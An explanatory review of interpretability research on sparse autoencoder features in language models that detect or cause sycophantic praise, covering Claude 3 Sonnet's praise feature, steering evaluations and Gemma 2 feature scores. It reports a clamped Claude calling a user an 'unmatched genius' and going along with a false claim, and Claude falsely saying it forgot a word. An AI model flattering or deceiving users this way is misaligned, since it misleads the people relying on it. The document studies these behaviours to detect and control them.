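# Sparse autoencoder features that detect flattery and features that cause it in language models

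## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and what it means to detect or drive flattery

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model. It rewrites that activity, a long list of numbers that a human reader can't interpret, as a sum of a few components, called features, from a very large set. Many features are active on text with a recognisable theme, such as a famous bridge, a bug in a computer program, or a person in grief. Some are active on flattery. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports one such feature, labelled "sycophantic praise", in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic.

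Such a feature may detect flattery, cause the model to write it, or do both. An engineer who wants to know when a chatbot is flattering its users needs a feature that detects flattery, but to stop the flattery, they need one that causes it. It is a separate question whether a feature that causes flattery also reveals a motive, meaning a state that produces flattery as a means to some end.

### Tokens and the residual stream

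A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) expresses the probability of a whole text as the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on.

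A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as $x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$, where $x_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$. The term $a_\ell$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m_\ell$ comes from a feed-forward network that works on the current position alone. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the list after the last layer. Because each layer updates the list by addition, an experimenter can also add a list of numbers to it halfway up the stack, and the later layers will process the addition along with everything else.

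### Encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty

A single entry in the residual stream seldom corresponds to a single concept. The usual explanation, which Templeton and colleagues adopt as a hypothesis, is that a model represents concepts as directions, meaning fixed patterns across all the entries. Under this hypothesis, the model can have more directions than entries because the directions are only almost perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions.

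Let $x$ be the residual stream at one token position. The encoder computes how strongly each feature $i$ is on:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i\cdot x+b_i\right)$$

The list $w_i$ holds the learned encoder weights of feature $i$, the product $w_i\cdot x$ measures how far $x$ matches them, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The result $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation. The decoder then rebuilds the residual stream from the activations:

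$$\hat{x}=b^{\mathrm{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{F}f_i(x)\,d_i$$

$F$ is the number of features, $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds, $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a learned constant, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over a large body of text:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i}f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term grows as the reconstruction gets worse. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds to the loss for every feature that is on, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the direction, the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by using tiny activations and very long directions. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were on at a typical token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of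 the variance in the model's activity. The difference between the activity and its reconstruction, $x-\hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error.

This penalty has the known fault of shrinking the activations it is supposed to measure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, explains how later designs avoid this. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold below which a feature counts as off, and TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of features per input.

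In all these designs, the training objective depends on the model's internal activity, not on the text the model goes on to write. The encoder weights $w_i$ determine when a feature is active, and the direction $d_i$ determines what the later layers receive from it. The objective doesn't control how those layers use it, so training doesn't guarantee that a feature active on flattery plays any part in producing flattery.

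### Why one feature can be active in reading and in writing

A feature that merely detects flattery will also be active while the model writes flattery, because current language models use the same parameters to process input and produce output. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (Marklová, Milička and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this design with earlier ones that had separate pathways for input and output. Each token the model writes also becomes input to the next step. By the third word of a compliment, the residual stream carries information about the first two words, just as it would if someone else had typed them.

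Another reason is that models learn to predict text full of courtiers, salesmen and, as Templeton and colleagues put it, "sycophantic yes-men". To predict a courtier's next line well, a model has to represent somehow that he is flattering his king. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) argues more generally that a system very good at next-token prediction necessarily has some sort of understanding. The model can use the same representation of flattery when it predicts the assistant's next line.

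However, a model does not share all of its processing between writing text and judging it. Marklová and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write poems on 1,089 topics, then fed the same tokens back to it under two other prompts, one that rephrased the request for a poem and one that asked for a rating of the poem. Token probabilities changed by 0.010 on average under the rephrased request and by 0.034 under the rating request. Four other models showed the same pattern. The experiment measured output probabilities, not features, so it does not show which internal units differ between writing and judging. It does mean that a feature found to be active on flattery in a novel still needs to be checked on the model's own replies.

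### Sycophantic praise and sycophantic agreement

Flattery here means sycophantic praise, which is exaggerated praise of the user or the user's work. To measure exaggeration, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) scores the praise in a reply, $P$, estimates the praise that the situation warrants, $W$, and counts only the excess, $\max(0, P-W)$. Warranted praise increases with the quality of the user's contribution and decreases with the ability expected of that user. For example, warm congratulations for solving a simple sum would be excessive for an engineer but not for a five-year-old.

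People agree fairly well, though far from perfectly, on which praise is sycophantic. Two experienced schoolteachers who had not seen the research team's guidelines reached an agreement score of 0.581, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The research team found sycophantic praise in 15.1% of replies from GPT-5.4 and 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate depended heavily on the subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 41.9% in moral reasoning and 0.3% in chemistry.

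Sycophantic agreement is a different behaviour, in which a model repeats a user's false claim even though it answers correctly when asked neutrally. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5. A model agrees sycophantically if it answers 5 to this user but 6 to the plain question. The plain question is needed to rule out that the model simply doesn't know the answer. A model can praise the user and still answer 6, or answer 5 without praise, so a feature labelled "sycophancy" might concern either behaviour. This earlier paper also defines praise more loosely than the later one, counting any exaggerated praise of the user without distinguishing deserved from undeserved praise.

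### Two roles and three kinds of evidence

A feature detects flattery if its activation tracks whether flattery is present in the text the model is processing, and it drives flattery if changing its activation changes how much flattery the model writes. A feature may do both, either or neither. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) makes a closely related distinction between "input features" and "output features". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, urge the field to use the language of causal inference, in which detecting is an association and driving is the effect of an intervention. Evidence that a feature detects flattery is therefore not enough to show that it drives flattery.

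Showing that a feature detects something and showing that it drives the model's output take separate experiments, as a feature for errors in computer code illustrates. Templeton and colleagues found it active on a misspelt variable in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on a spelling mistake in ordinary English. These results were evidence only of detection. They then forced the feature to three times its highest observed activation while the model processed correct code, and the model wrote an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they forced the feature strongly negative on faulty code, the model produced the output that the code would have given without the bug. These interventions showed that the feature also drives the model's output.

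Experimenters intervene in three main ways. *Steering* adds a direction to the residual stream while the model runs, $x' = x+\alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction may be a feature's $d_i$, or it may come from labelled examples without any autoencoder. The common choice is the difference-in-means direction,

$$d=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}x\;-\;\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}x,$$

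the average internal state on a set $D^+$ of examples with the behaviour minus the average on a set $D^-$ without it. It is cheap and needs no training, but it absorbs whatever else differs between the two sets. If the flattering examples contain more exclamation marks, so does the direction.

*Clamping* fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value $c$, often a multiple of its observed maximum. Templeton and colleagues do this at every token and leave the reconstruction error in place, which amounts to

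$$x'=x+\left(c-f_i(x)\right)d_i.$$

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the error should stay because an experimenter who replaces $x$ with the edited reconstruction also removes the error, and so measures the combined effect of both changes. *Ablation* removes a feature or direction. For a feature, this means setting $c=0$ in the formula, so ablation changes nothing where the feature was already off.

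Measuring a feature's activation, raising it and removing it each support a different conclusion. Activation data can show that a feature detects flattery, provided that the test texts include near misses as well as flattery, since a feature that seems to track flattery may instead track superlatives or the word "you". These data give little evidence of whether the feature drives flattery. Templeton and colleagues tested two short prompts and found a correlation of 0.12 between how strongly each active feature was on and how much the output changed when they ablated it.

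Raising a feature's activation tests whether more of that feature is enough to produce flattery in the contexts tested. A positive result leaves open whether the model produces flattery that way without intervention. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features beyond any value seen in ordinary text to get interesting effects, and at extreme values the model produced nonsense. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a subtler problem, in which a direction combines a part that distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on later layers with an unrelated part that does affect the output. Intervening along the combined direction changes the model's answer by a route the model does not normally use. A direction could therefore appear to cause flattery because it combines a detector that has no effect on the output with a normally inactive path to gushing language.

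Removing a feature, called ablation, tests whether the model needs it to flatter. If flattery drops, either the model's flattery on those inputs depended on the feature or the removal damaged the model more generally. Checking whether unrelated behaviour suffers as much can distinguish the two, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures this as the ratio of the intended effect to the average side effect. If flattery doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of features behind the assistant character, avoids ablation because it often misses real causes. The model holds the same information at several tokens, so a behaviour removed at one position returns from another.

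*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) uses logic gates to explain how a component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. In an OR gate, either input is enough, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. An AND gate needs both inputs, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient alone. If clamping a feature high raises flattery but ablating it changes nothing, the feature may normally cause flattery, with another component compensating when it is removed. It may also be a feature that can produce flattery when clamped but plays no part in the model's normal flattery. These two results can't distinguish between the explanations.

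### A constructed example

The following example and all its numbers are invented. One model performs four tasks. It summarises a courtier's speech to his king, responds to a user's mediocre poem (usually with gushing praise), defines the word "flattery", and responds to a user's excellent proof with deserved praise. The flattery rate is the share of replies that contain sycophantic praise of the user. In each cell, the first number is the feature's peak activation during the task, on a scale from 0 to 10, with no intervention. The percentages are flattery rates with the feature clamped to five times its maximum ("raised") and to zero ("removed").

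| Task | Flattery rate, no intervention | Pure detector | Pure driver | Both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtier's speech | 1% | 8; raised 1%, removed 1% | 0; raised 70%, removed 1% | 8; raised 75%, removed 1% |
| Mediocre poem | 60% | 8; raised 60%, removed 60% | 6; raised 95%, removed 15% | 8; raised 95%, removed 20% |
| Definition of flattery | 1% | 1; raised 1%, removed 1% | 0; raised 65%, removed 1% | 1; raised 70%, removed 1% |
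| Excellent proof | 5% | 1; raised 5%, removed 5% | 6; raised 40%, removed 2% | 1; raised 45%, removed 5% |

All three features are active on the poem, the one task where the model flatters, so a researcher who looked only at activity there could not tell which role each feature plays. The courtier's speech distinguishes the pure driver, which stays off even though the text is full of flattery. In this example, the driver responds to users showing their own work, so it is also active on the excellent proof. The praise it promotes there is mostly earned, so less of it counts as sycophantic. Removing the pure detector on the poem shows that it does not cause the flattery, because the model still flatters without it.

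The other two tasks test whether the feature is mislabelled. A feature for flattery as a topic would activate strongly on the definition, and a feature for praise of any kind would activate strongly on the reply to the excellent proof.

When a feature activates is only limited evidence of whether it detects flattery or drives it. The driver is active by the end of the user's message, before the reply begins, whereas the detector should activate only at the first flattering phrase. But the residual stream also carries signals about tokens the model is likely to write next, as Vennemeyer and colleagues note in their 2025 paper. A detector could therefore activate early, in response to signals of a compliment that other features have already made likely.

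When the model summarizes the courtier's speech, the feature that both detects and drives flattery is fully active, but the model flatters nobody. At its ordinary strength, the feature causes flattery only when there is a user with something to praise. Clamped to five times its maximum at every token, it overrides the task. A monitor built on this feature would raise a false alarm whenever a user pasted in a fawning letter. The feature may still affect the summary, even though removing it leaves the flattery rate at 1%. Without it, the model might describe the courtier as sincere. The pure detector can also shape what the model writes about flattery without changing how much it flatters.

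## The sycophantic praise feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

The sycophantic praise feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is labeled 1M/847723 because it is number 847,723 in the smallest of the three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained, which has about a million features. All three work on the residual stream halfway through the model. The team chose that layer because they expected to find abstract features there. The residual stream is also smaller than the model's feed-forward layers, so training on it takes less compute.

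The team could not inspect millions of features one by one, so they usually gave the model a short text on some topic and listed the features most active on it. They often discarded features that were also active on a contrasting text, then used labels written by a language model to get a rough idea of what each remaining feature was about. The praise feature was one of those they found quickly, from one or two example texts.

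The autoencoders learned their features from text that resembled Claude's pretraining data and included none of the human-assistant dialogues Anthropic had used to fine-tune Claude. The praise feature therefore reflects how the model processes flattery between other people, and claims about how it behaves in Claude's own conversations need separate evidence.

### The texts that activate the feature

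Templeton and colleagues illustrate the feature with excerpts from some of the 20 texts that activate it most. They read like film and television dialogue. One character drinks to the health of the "greatest, and most popular Emperor Nero". Another tells "great lord Aku" that his wisdom is unquestionable, and another promises "your Czarness" to get rid of an enemy. One excerpt is a string of exclamations calling a man handsome, elegant, strong and powerful.

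These excerpts fit the label "sycophantic praise", but they would also fit a feature for servants addressing rulers, or one for praise full of superlatives. None of the printed excerpts contains measured praise for good work, so readers can't tell from them whether the feature responds specifically to flattery or to praise in general.

The 34-million-feature autoencoder contains a feature for sarcastic praise, 34M/19415708. Its excerpts come largely from internet arguments, such as one where a commenter begs another for more of his "amazing market insight". The wording is close to flattery, but the speaker means to insult. This feature suggests that the model represents the difference. But the sycophantic praise feature comes from a different autoencoder, and Templeton and colleagues don't report whether it stays off when the praise is sarcastic. They did find that a larger autoencoder can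 divide a broad feature into narrower ones. For example, one feature for San Francisco in the smallest autoencoder became eleven in the largest. The sycophantic praise feature could be a broad one that covers sincere, servile and mocking compliments.

The "yeah, me too" feature, 34M/19922975, is active when a speaker claims to share someone's experience. In its excerpts, people reply that they are orphans too, or that they also have braces. Such replies may win the listener's goodwill, but they don't praise the listener. They aren't sycophantic agreement either, since the listener hasn't made a false claim. Templeton and colleagues group this feature with the two praise features under sycophancy. They describe the features in this group as causal, but show a steered reply only for the sycophantic praise feature.

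Another feature in the largest autoencoder, for influence and manipulation, is active on a passage about saying anything to win another person's favor. This is closer to a motive for flattery than to flattery itself. Templeton and colleagues don't report whether this feature and the praise feature are ever active together.

The most activating texts also give little idea of what a feature does at ordinary strength. For four other features, the team had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well each of roughly a thousand activating texts matched the label. Texts with strong activations matched well, and those with weak activations less well. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that by Anthropic's own ratings, a typical text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. It compares naming a feature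 after its top examples to naming water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by arguing that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. The praise feature was not rated this way, so its label is well supported only for its strongest activations. Weak activation in a conversation with a user would therefore be poor evidence of flattery.

### The "Stop and smell the roses" test

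To test whether the feature also causes flattery, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" and asked what Claude thought of it. Without intervention, Claude replied that the saying was a well-known idiom dating to at least the 1800s and explained its meaning. It added that the user hadn't invented the saying, but that it was a good one.

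The team then clamped the praise feature to five times its highest activation in the autoencoder's training data and gave Claude the same message. Claude now called the saying "brilliant and insightful" and told the user that they had a gift for profound statements. It predicted that the saying would go down in history as one of the greatest things a human being had ever said. The reply ended: "You are an unmatched genius and I am humbled in your presence!" (The label above this reply gives the feature's number as 844723, apparently a misprint.)

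This effect matches both the content and the tone of the texts that activate the feature. Claude addresses the user much as the characters in the excerpts address Nero and Aku. Its praise is far more extravagant than that of a chatbot that overpraises a poem.

Besides increasing the praise, the clamp stopped Claude from correcting the user's claim to have invented the saying. Claude made the correction in its normal reply, but in the clamped reply it wrote of "your new saying". Claude evidently had the correct information and went along with the false claim anyway, which comes close to sycophantic agreement. The feature may promote agreement as well as praise. Or it may promote only praise, and a model that has started praising someone for inventing a saying is unlikely to add that the saying is two centuries old. One reply isn't enough to tell which happened. A prompt that offers something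 to praise but contains no false claim could separate the two explanations.

### How far the test supports a driving role

Raising this feature was enough to make Claude flatter the user on this prompt. A comparison in the paper's appendix suggests that the result depended on the particular direction used for steering. For seven features that had steered the model successfully, the team also built a difference-in-means direction from the one or two examples used to find the feature, adding contrasting examples where needed. They tried steering with these directions at various strengths, which they tuned by hand. The directions worked about as well as the features for gender bias and agreement, but failed for the other five, including sycophancy. The team notes that a direction built from more examples might work as well as a feature or better.

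Templeton and colleagues published one prompt for the praise feature, with one reply for each setting. The replies show that the effect can happen, but not how often. A reader can't tell whether the clamped model flatters every user who shares an idea, or whether it would also flatter someone who asks for a train timetable.

The activation was also far outside the feature's observed range. The team suspect they needed such high values because they changed only one feature at a time, whereas in ordinary text a feature is often active together with several related ones. If they are right, natural flattery involves a group of features, and clamping must produce the group's effect through only one of them. It is also unclear how five times the maximum compares with the feature's activation in conversations, because the maximum comes from text without assistant dialogues and the team give no figure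 for Claude's replies.

Later research suggests that this distance can matter. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many intervention methods often push a model into internal states it doesn't reach by itself. Sometimes this is harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. In other cases, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains, the intervention produces the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model never normally uses.

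In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the size of steering directions with the change that occurs naturally when a model goes from one task state to another. Steering at the natural size did very little. The steering that worked was 77 times the typical natural change in one model and 26 times in the other, and produced 54% and 82% of their reference effect, respectively. They steered with average activation differences rather than autoencoder features, and on tasks unrelated to flattery, so these multiples can't be compared directly with Anthropic's factor of five. The results do show that steering can work without recreating the state a model is in when it does the same thing unaided.

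The clamp also covered the user's message, so Claude processed the claim about the roses with the feature's activation already raised. The feature may have made flattering words more likely in the reply. It may instead have changed how Claude represented the message, for example by making an ordinary user seem like someone who expects lavish praise. Both would count as causing flattery in the sense used here, but an engineer who wanted to prevent flattery would intervene at a different point in each case.

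Ablating the praise feature would give better evidence about Claude's ordinary behaviour, but Templeton and colleagues don't report doing so. They ablated other features on a few short completions, such as one about a man who wants to be alone and two about the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Ablating the praise feature would require a prompt on which Claude flatters the user without intervention, such as a request for feedback on a mediocre poem. The roses prompt wouldn't work, because Claude's normal response to it didn't flatter the user.

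The paper also doesn't show whether the feature is active when Claude flatters someone without intervention. Its case study of deception comes closer to this kind of evidence, for a different behaviour. When a user told Claude to forget a word, Claude claimed to have done so, which is impossible for a model of this kind. The team examined the features that were active just before the reply and found one for inner conflict. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. The study therefore started from a false statement that Claude made without intervention, and from a feature that was already active. A similar study of flattery would start from a natural reply in which Claude overpraises someone. OpenAI's later attribution work also starts from natural replies.

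On present evidence, the praise feature is what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle, a direction that an experimenter can use to shift the output. They argue that a claim about how the model itself represents a concept needs more evidence, because the direction might mix several concepts and other directions might work equally well. Stronger evidence would include showing that the effect holds across different kinds of text and is specific to the concept.

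### Knowing about flattery, being able to flatter, and flattering

Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of such features. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and lying in the real world. The same distinction applies to flattery. The excerpts about Nero and Aku are evidence that Claude represents flattery, and the clamped reply is evidence that it can write flattery when an experimenter forces that representation to be strongly active. Neither result shows whether Claude flatters its users in normal operation, or whether it uses this feature when it does.

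A more disturbing experiment in the same paper shows why what a model can do may differ from what it normally does. When the team clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Claude alternated between racist abuse and denunciations of itself for writing it. They stress that this doesn't mean the model would normally write such things, since the clamp forced it to do something it was trained to resist. The roses reply is a harmless example of the same effect, because Claude normally corrected the user and the clamp overrode that response.

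Anthropic wrote in its public summary of the research that the feature's presence doesn't mean that Claude will be sycophantic, "merely that it could be". Because changing features changes behaviour in matching ways, Anthropic also concluded that the features are likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world and uses those representations. For the praise feature, the published evidence supports only the first claim, because the stronger second claim depends on the feature having a similar effect at its natural strength, which the team didn't test.

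### The October 2024 evaluation of feature steering

A few months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested more systematically whether the texts that activate a feature predict the effect of raising that feature's activation. It covered 29 features from the largest autoencoder, most of them related to social bias or politics. These included the "yeah, me too" feature but not the praise feature, and none of the tests measured flattery, so the study is relevant to flattery only as a test of the general method.

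The team varied the strength of each feature from −20 to 20 and sampled ten answers from Claude to each multiple-choice question. They used two standard tests, MMLU for general knowledge and PubMedQA for biomedical research, to check whether steering damaged the model's abilities. They used BBQ to measure nine kinds of social bias, and also asked for the model's opinions on abortion and immigration.

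At steering strengths between −5 and 5, Claude's accuracy on the knowledge tests stayed close to normal for all 29 features, but it fell sharply beyond that range. The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) illustrates the change with a feature for awareness of gender bias and a request to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, Claude offered completions with both "he" and "she". At strength 5, it used "she" and remarked that nursing had historically been a female-dominated profession. At 12, it ignored the nurse and rambled about men in elementary teaching.

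In their earlier paper, Templeton and colleagues clamped the same gender feature to five times its maximum and got much the same reply about nurses as at strength 5 here. The two scales therefore seem to match, which would put the flattering reply about the roses at the edge of the usable range. So the clamp probably hadn't simply broken the model. The model's internal state could still be unnatural, because a model can answer exam questions while one of its features is far above any level it normally reaches.

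Within the usable range, many features affected the model in the direction their labels suggested. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, while raising one for left-wing politics reduced them by 47%. At strength 5, a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered the age-bias score by 17% compared with no steering, without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

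Other effects were hard to predict from the activating texts. Raising the feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the gender-bias score by 10%, although the feature is active on discussions of the problem. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may have overemphasised gender in its answers, as the reply about nurses did. A feature's label describes the topic of the texts that activate it, but doesn't indicate whether strengthening the feature will make the model practise something, discuss it or avoid it. A feature that is active on flattery could make a model flatter people or point out flattery in others. The roses test was needed to show that the praise feature makes Claude flatter people.

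Steering also affected subjects on which the feature wasn't known to be active. The gender feature raised the age-bias score by 13%, more than it raised the gender-bias score. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that there is a mismatch between the contexts that activate a feature and the behaviour it produces, but did not measure the mismatch overall. Later work on Google's Gemma 2 models does so by scoring features separately for what activates them and what they cause.

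Some of this spillover may come from associations the model has learned rather than from faulty features. Durmus also reports that when the team instructed Claude to adopt a position on abortion, without changing any features, the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16.3% to 51.45%, depending on the position. Opinions on the two subjects often go together in text, so changing one can change the other, whether through an instruction or a feature. Praise and agreement may be linked in the same way. That would explain why Claude accepted the false claim about the roses, even if no feature specifically about agreement was involved.

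Anthropic listed several ways to make steering experiments more precise. One is to steer only while the model writes its response, so that steering doesn't affect how it processes the user's message. Another is to multiply a feature's existing activation instead of adding a fixed amount, which changes the feature only where it is already active. Scaling the praise feature this way would test whether it contributes to flattery in conversations where Claude already activates it, rather than whether it can produce flattery anywhere.

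## Scoring features by what activates them and by what they change: Gemma 2

Anthropic's evaluation of feature steering found that the texts that activate a feature can be a poor guide to the effect of raising it. But the evaluation covered only 29 features, in a model whose internals are not public. Google's Gemma 2 models are public, and so is Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for them. Arad and colleagues used both to give thousands of features two scores. Each feature's direction points to certain words. One score measures how well the words that activate the feature match them, and the other measures how strongly the feature makes the model write them.

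### The logit lens

Both scores need a list of words for each feature. The list comes from the logit lens, a technique that reads words off a model's internal state without running the remaining layers.

A language model's last step is to rescale the final residual stream and multiply it by a matrix called the unembedding. This matrix holds one list of weights for each token in the vocabulary, about 256,000 lists in Gemma 2. The result is one number per token, called its logit:

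$$\ell(x)=W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(x)$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding and LN is the rescaling. A token's logit is high when $x$ points in a similar direction to that token's weights. The model then turns logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit, with the others unchanged, multiplies its odds of coming next by about 2.7.

The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist. It works on a feature's direction $d_i$ in the same way:

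$$\ell(f_i)=W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

The 20 tokens with the highest logits form the feature's word list, $L_i$. These are the tokens the feature would promote most if its contribution reached the output unchanged. The list approximates the feature's actual effect fairly well near the end of the model, where few layers remain to alter the contribution, but much less accurately near the start.

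### The input score and the output score

To compute the input score, Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 sentences on which a feature is strongly active. In each sentence they picked out the token where the activation peaks. If $T_i$ is the collection of these tokens, the input score is the share of them that also appear in the feature's word list:

$$S_{\text{in}}=\frac{|\{t\in T_i : t\in L_i\}|}{|T_i|}$$

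The word list for feature 9508 in layer 8 consists of variants of "primary", with and without capitals. Its input score is 0.822, consistent with 37 matches out of 45 tokens, so the feature is active mostly on the word its direction points to. The list for feature 8827 in layer 22 consists of variants of "hair", but its input score is 0, meaning that none of the tokens that activate it most strongly are on the list.

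The output score needs an intervention. The team gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and raised the feature by ten times the activation of the most active feature on that text. They then looked for the token from $L_i$ that ranked highest among the model's predictions. If this token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, its weighted probability is

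$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

and the output score is the change that the intervention produces:

$$S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}}$$

The "hair" feature has an output score of 0.808. Since the factor in brackets can't exceed 1, the token's probability after the intervention is at least 0.808. A token with that probability must be the top prediction, so the factor is almost exactly 1 and the probability is about 0.81. With the feature raised, the model would follow "In my experience," with the same hair word about four times in five. The "primary" feature has a score of about 0.000005, so raising it leaves the words on its list almost as unlikely as before.

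Longer texts show the same difference. The team had the model continue "She saw a". With the "hair" feature at a moderate strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, it repeated "hair" over and over. With the "primary" feature at a moderate strength, it wrote a sentence about a teacher, which the team counted as no effect. At a high strength, it repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary".

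The "primary" feature therefore does change the output. It marks the current word as "primary", and later layers use that to predict what usually follows the word. A feature with a low output score doesn't promote the words on its own list, but it can still promote others. A feature that marked a message as containing the user's own poem could lead to praise in the same indirect way, with an output score close to zero.

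### How the scores change with depth

Arad and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features in each layer, for a total of 2,600 in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of each model's layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between mostly scored low on both.

Few features had both high input and high output scores, and those that did often steered less cleanly than the "hair" feature. For example, feature 6820 in layer 18 of the smaller model has an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215, and "contact" is the first word on its list. Raising the feature made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. "Lenses" is further down the same list, so it counts towards the output score even though the model is completing the phrase "contact lenses".

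The two scores measure only whether a feature responds to particular tokens and promotes those same tokens, so these results do not mean that features seldom both detect a concept and cause the model to express it. For example, a feature that activates on "genius" and promotes "brilliant" might score low on one or both measures, although both words express praise.

### Choosing features to steer with

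The output score can be used to discard features that won't steer the model. The team generated short continuations of 50 neutral openings and counted how many tokens from each feature's list appeared. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random brought no significant improvement. The test is partly circular because the output score and the token count use the same list.

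AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, provides a more independent test. A language model gives each steered reply separate scores from 0 to 2 for containing the intended concept, relating to the instruction, and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low, so a reply that repeats "hair" fifty times scores close to zero even though it contains the concept.

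The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B at two layers. LoRA further trains the model on examples of the concept, using little compute.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means direction | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder features, AxBench's own figures | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun by Arad and colleagues without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
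| The same, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| The same, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold gain, but they are comparing their filtered features with AxBench's published figures. Filtering multiplied the score from their own unfiltered rerun by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered averages also exclude concepts that have no strong feature.

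Prompting still scored about twice as high as the best filtered features, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants a chatbot to flatter. But prompting doesn't show which internal features cause flattery, and identifying those still requires intervening on them.

### Why a flattery feature could score low on both

Both scores count tokens, but flattery has no fixed list of words. The word "brilliant" is flattery when it describes a clumsy poem but not when it describes an excellent proof. A reply can also flatter in plain words, for example by telling a beginner that professionals will envy them.

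A feature that promotes words of praise could therefore get a high output score without being specific to flattery. For example, feature 9569 in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promotes "perfection", "perfect" and "flawless". Raising it might make replies more flattering, but it might equally make the model write about perfect scores and flawless diamonds. A feature that makes the model overpraise whatever the user has produced could get a score near zero, because the right words differ from case to case. The neutral opening "In my experience," adds to the problem because it contains neither a user nor any work to praise.

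A feature's scores also depend on its layer. Researchers often look for abstract features in the middle layers, and Anthropic found its sycophantic praise feature halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. If Claude resembles Gemma 2 in this respect, that feature might well score low on both measures, even though raising its activation produced lavish praise.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, offer an explanation for the low scores in the middle layers, based on the weights of the model and the autoencoder. They analyse a feature's encoder weights and decoder direction separately. Multiplying the encoder weights by the model's input vocabulary indicates which tokens activate the feature. Multiplying the decoder direction by the output vocabulary, as the logit lens does, indicates which tokens the feature promotes. They also multiply the decoder direction by the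 weights of the next attention layer, which indicates whether the feature changes which earlier positions a token position attends to, or how much later positions attend to it.

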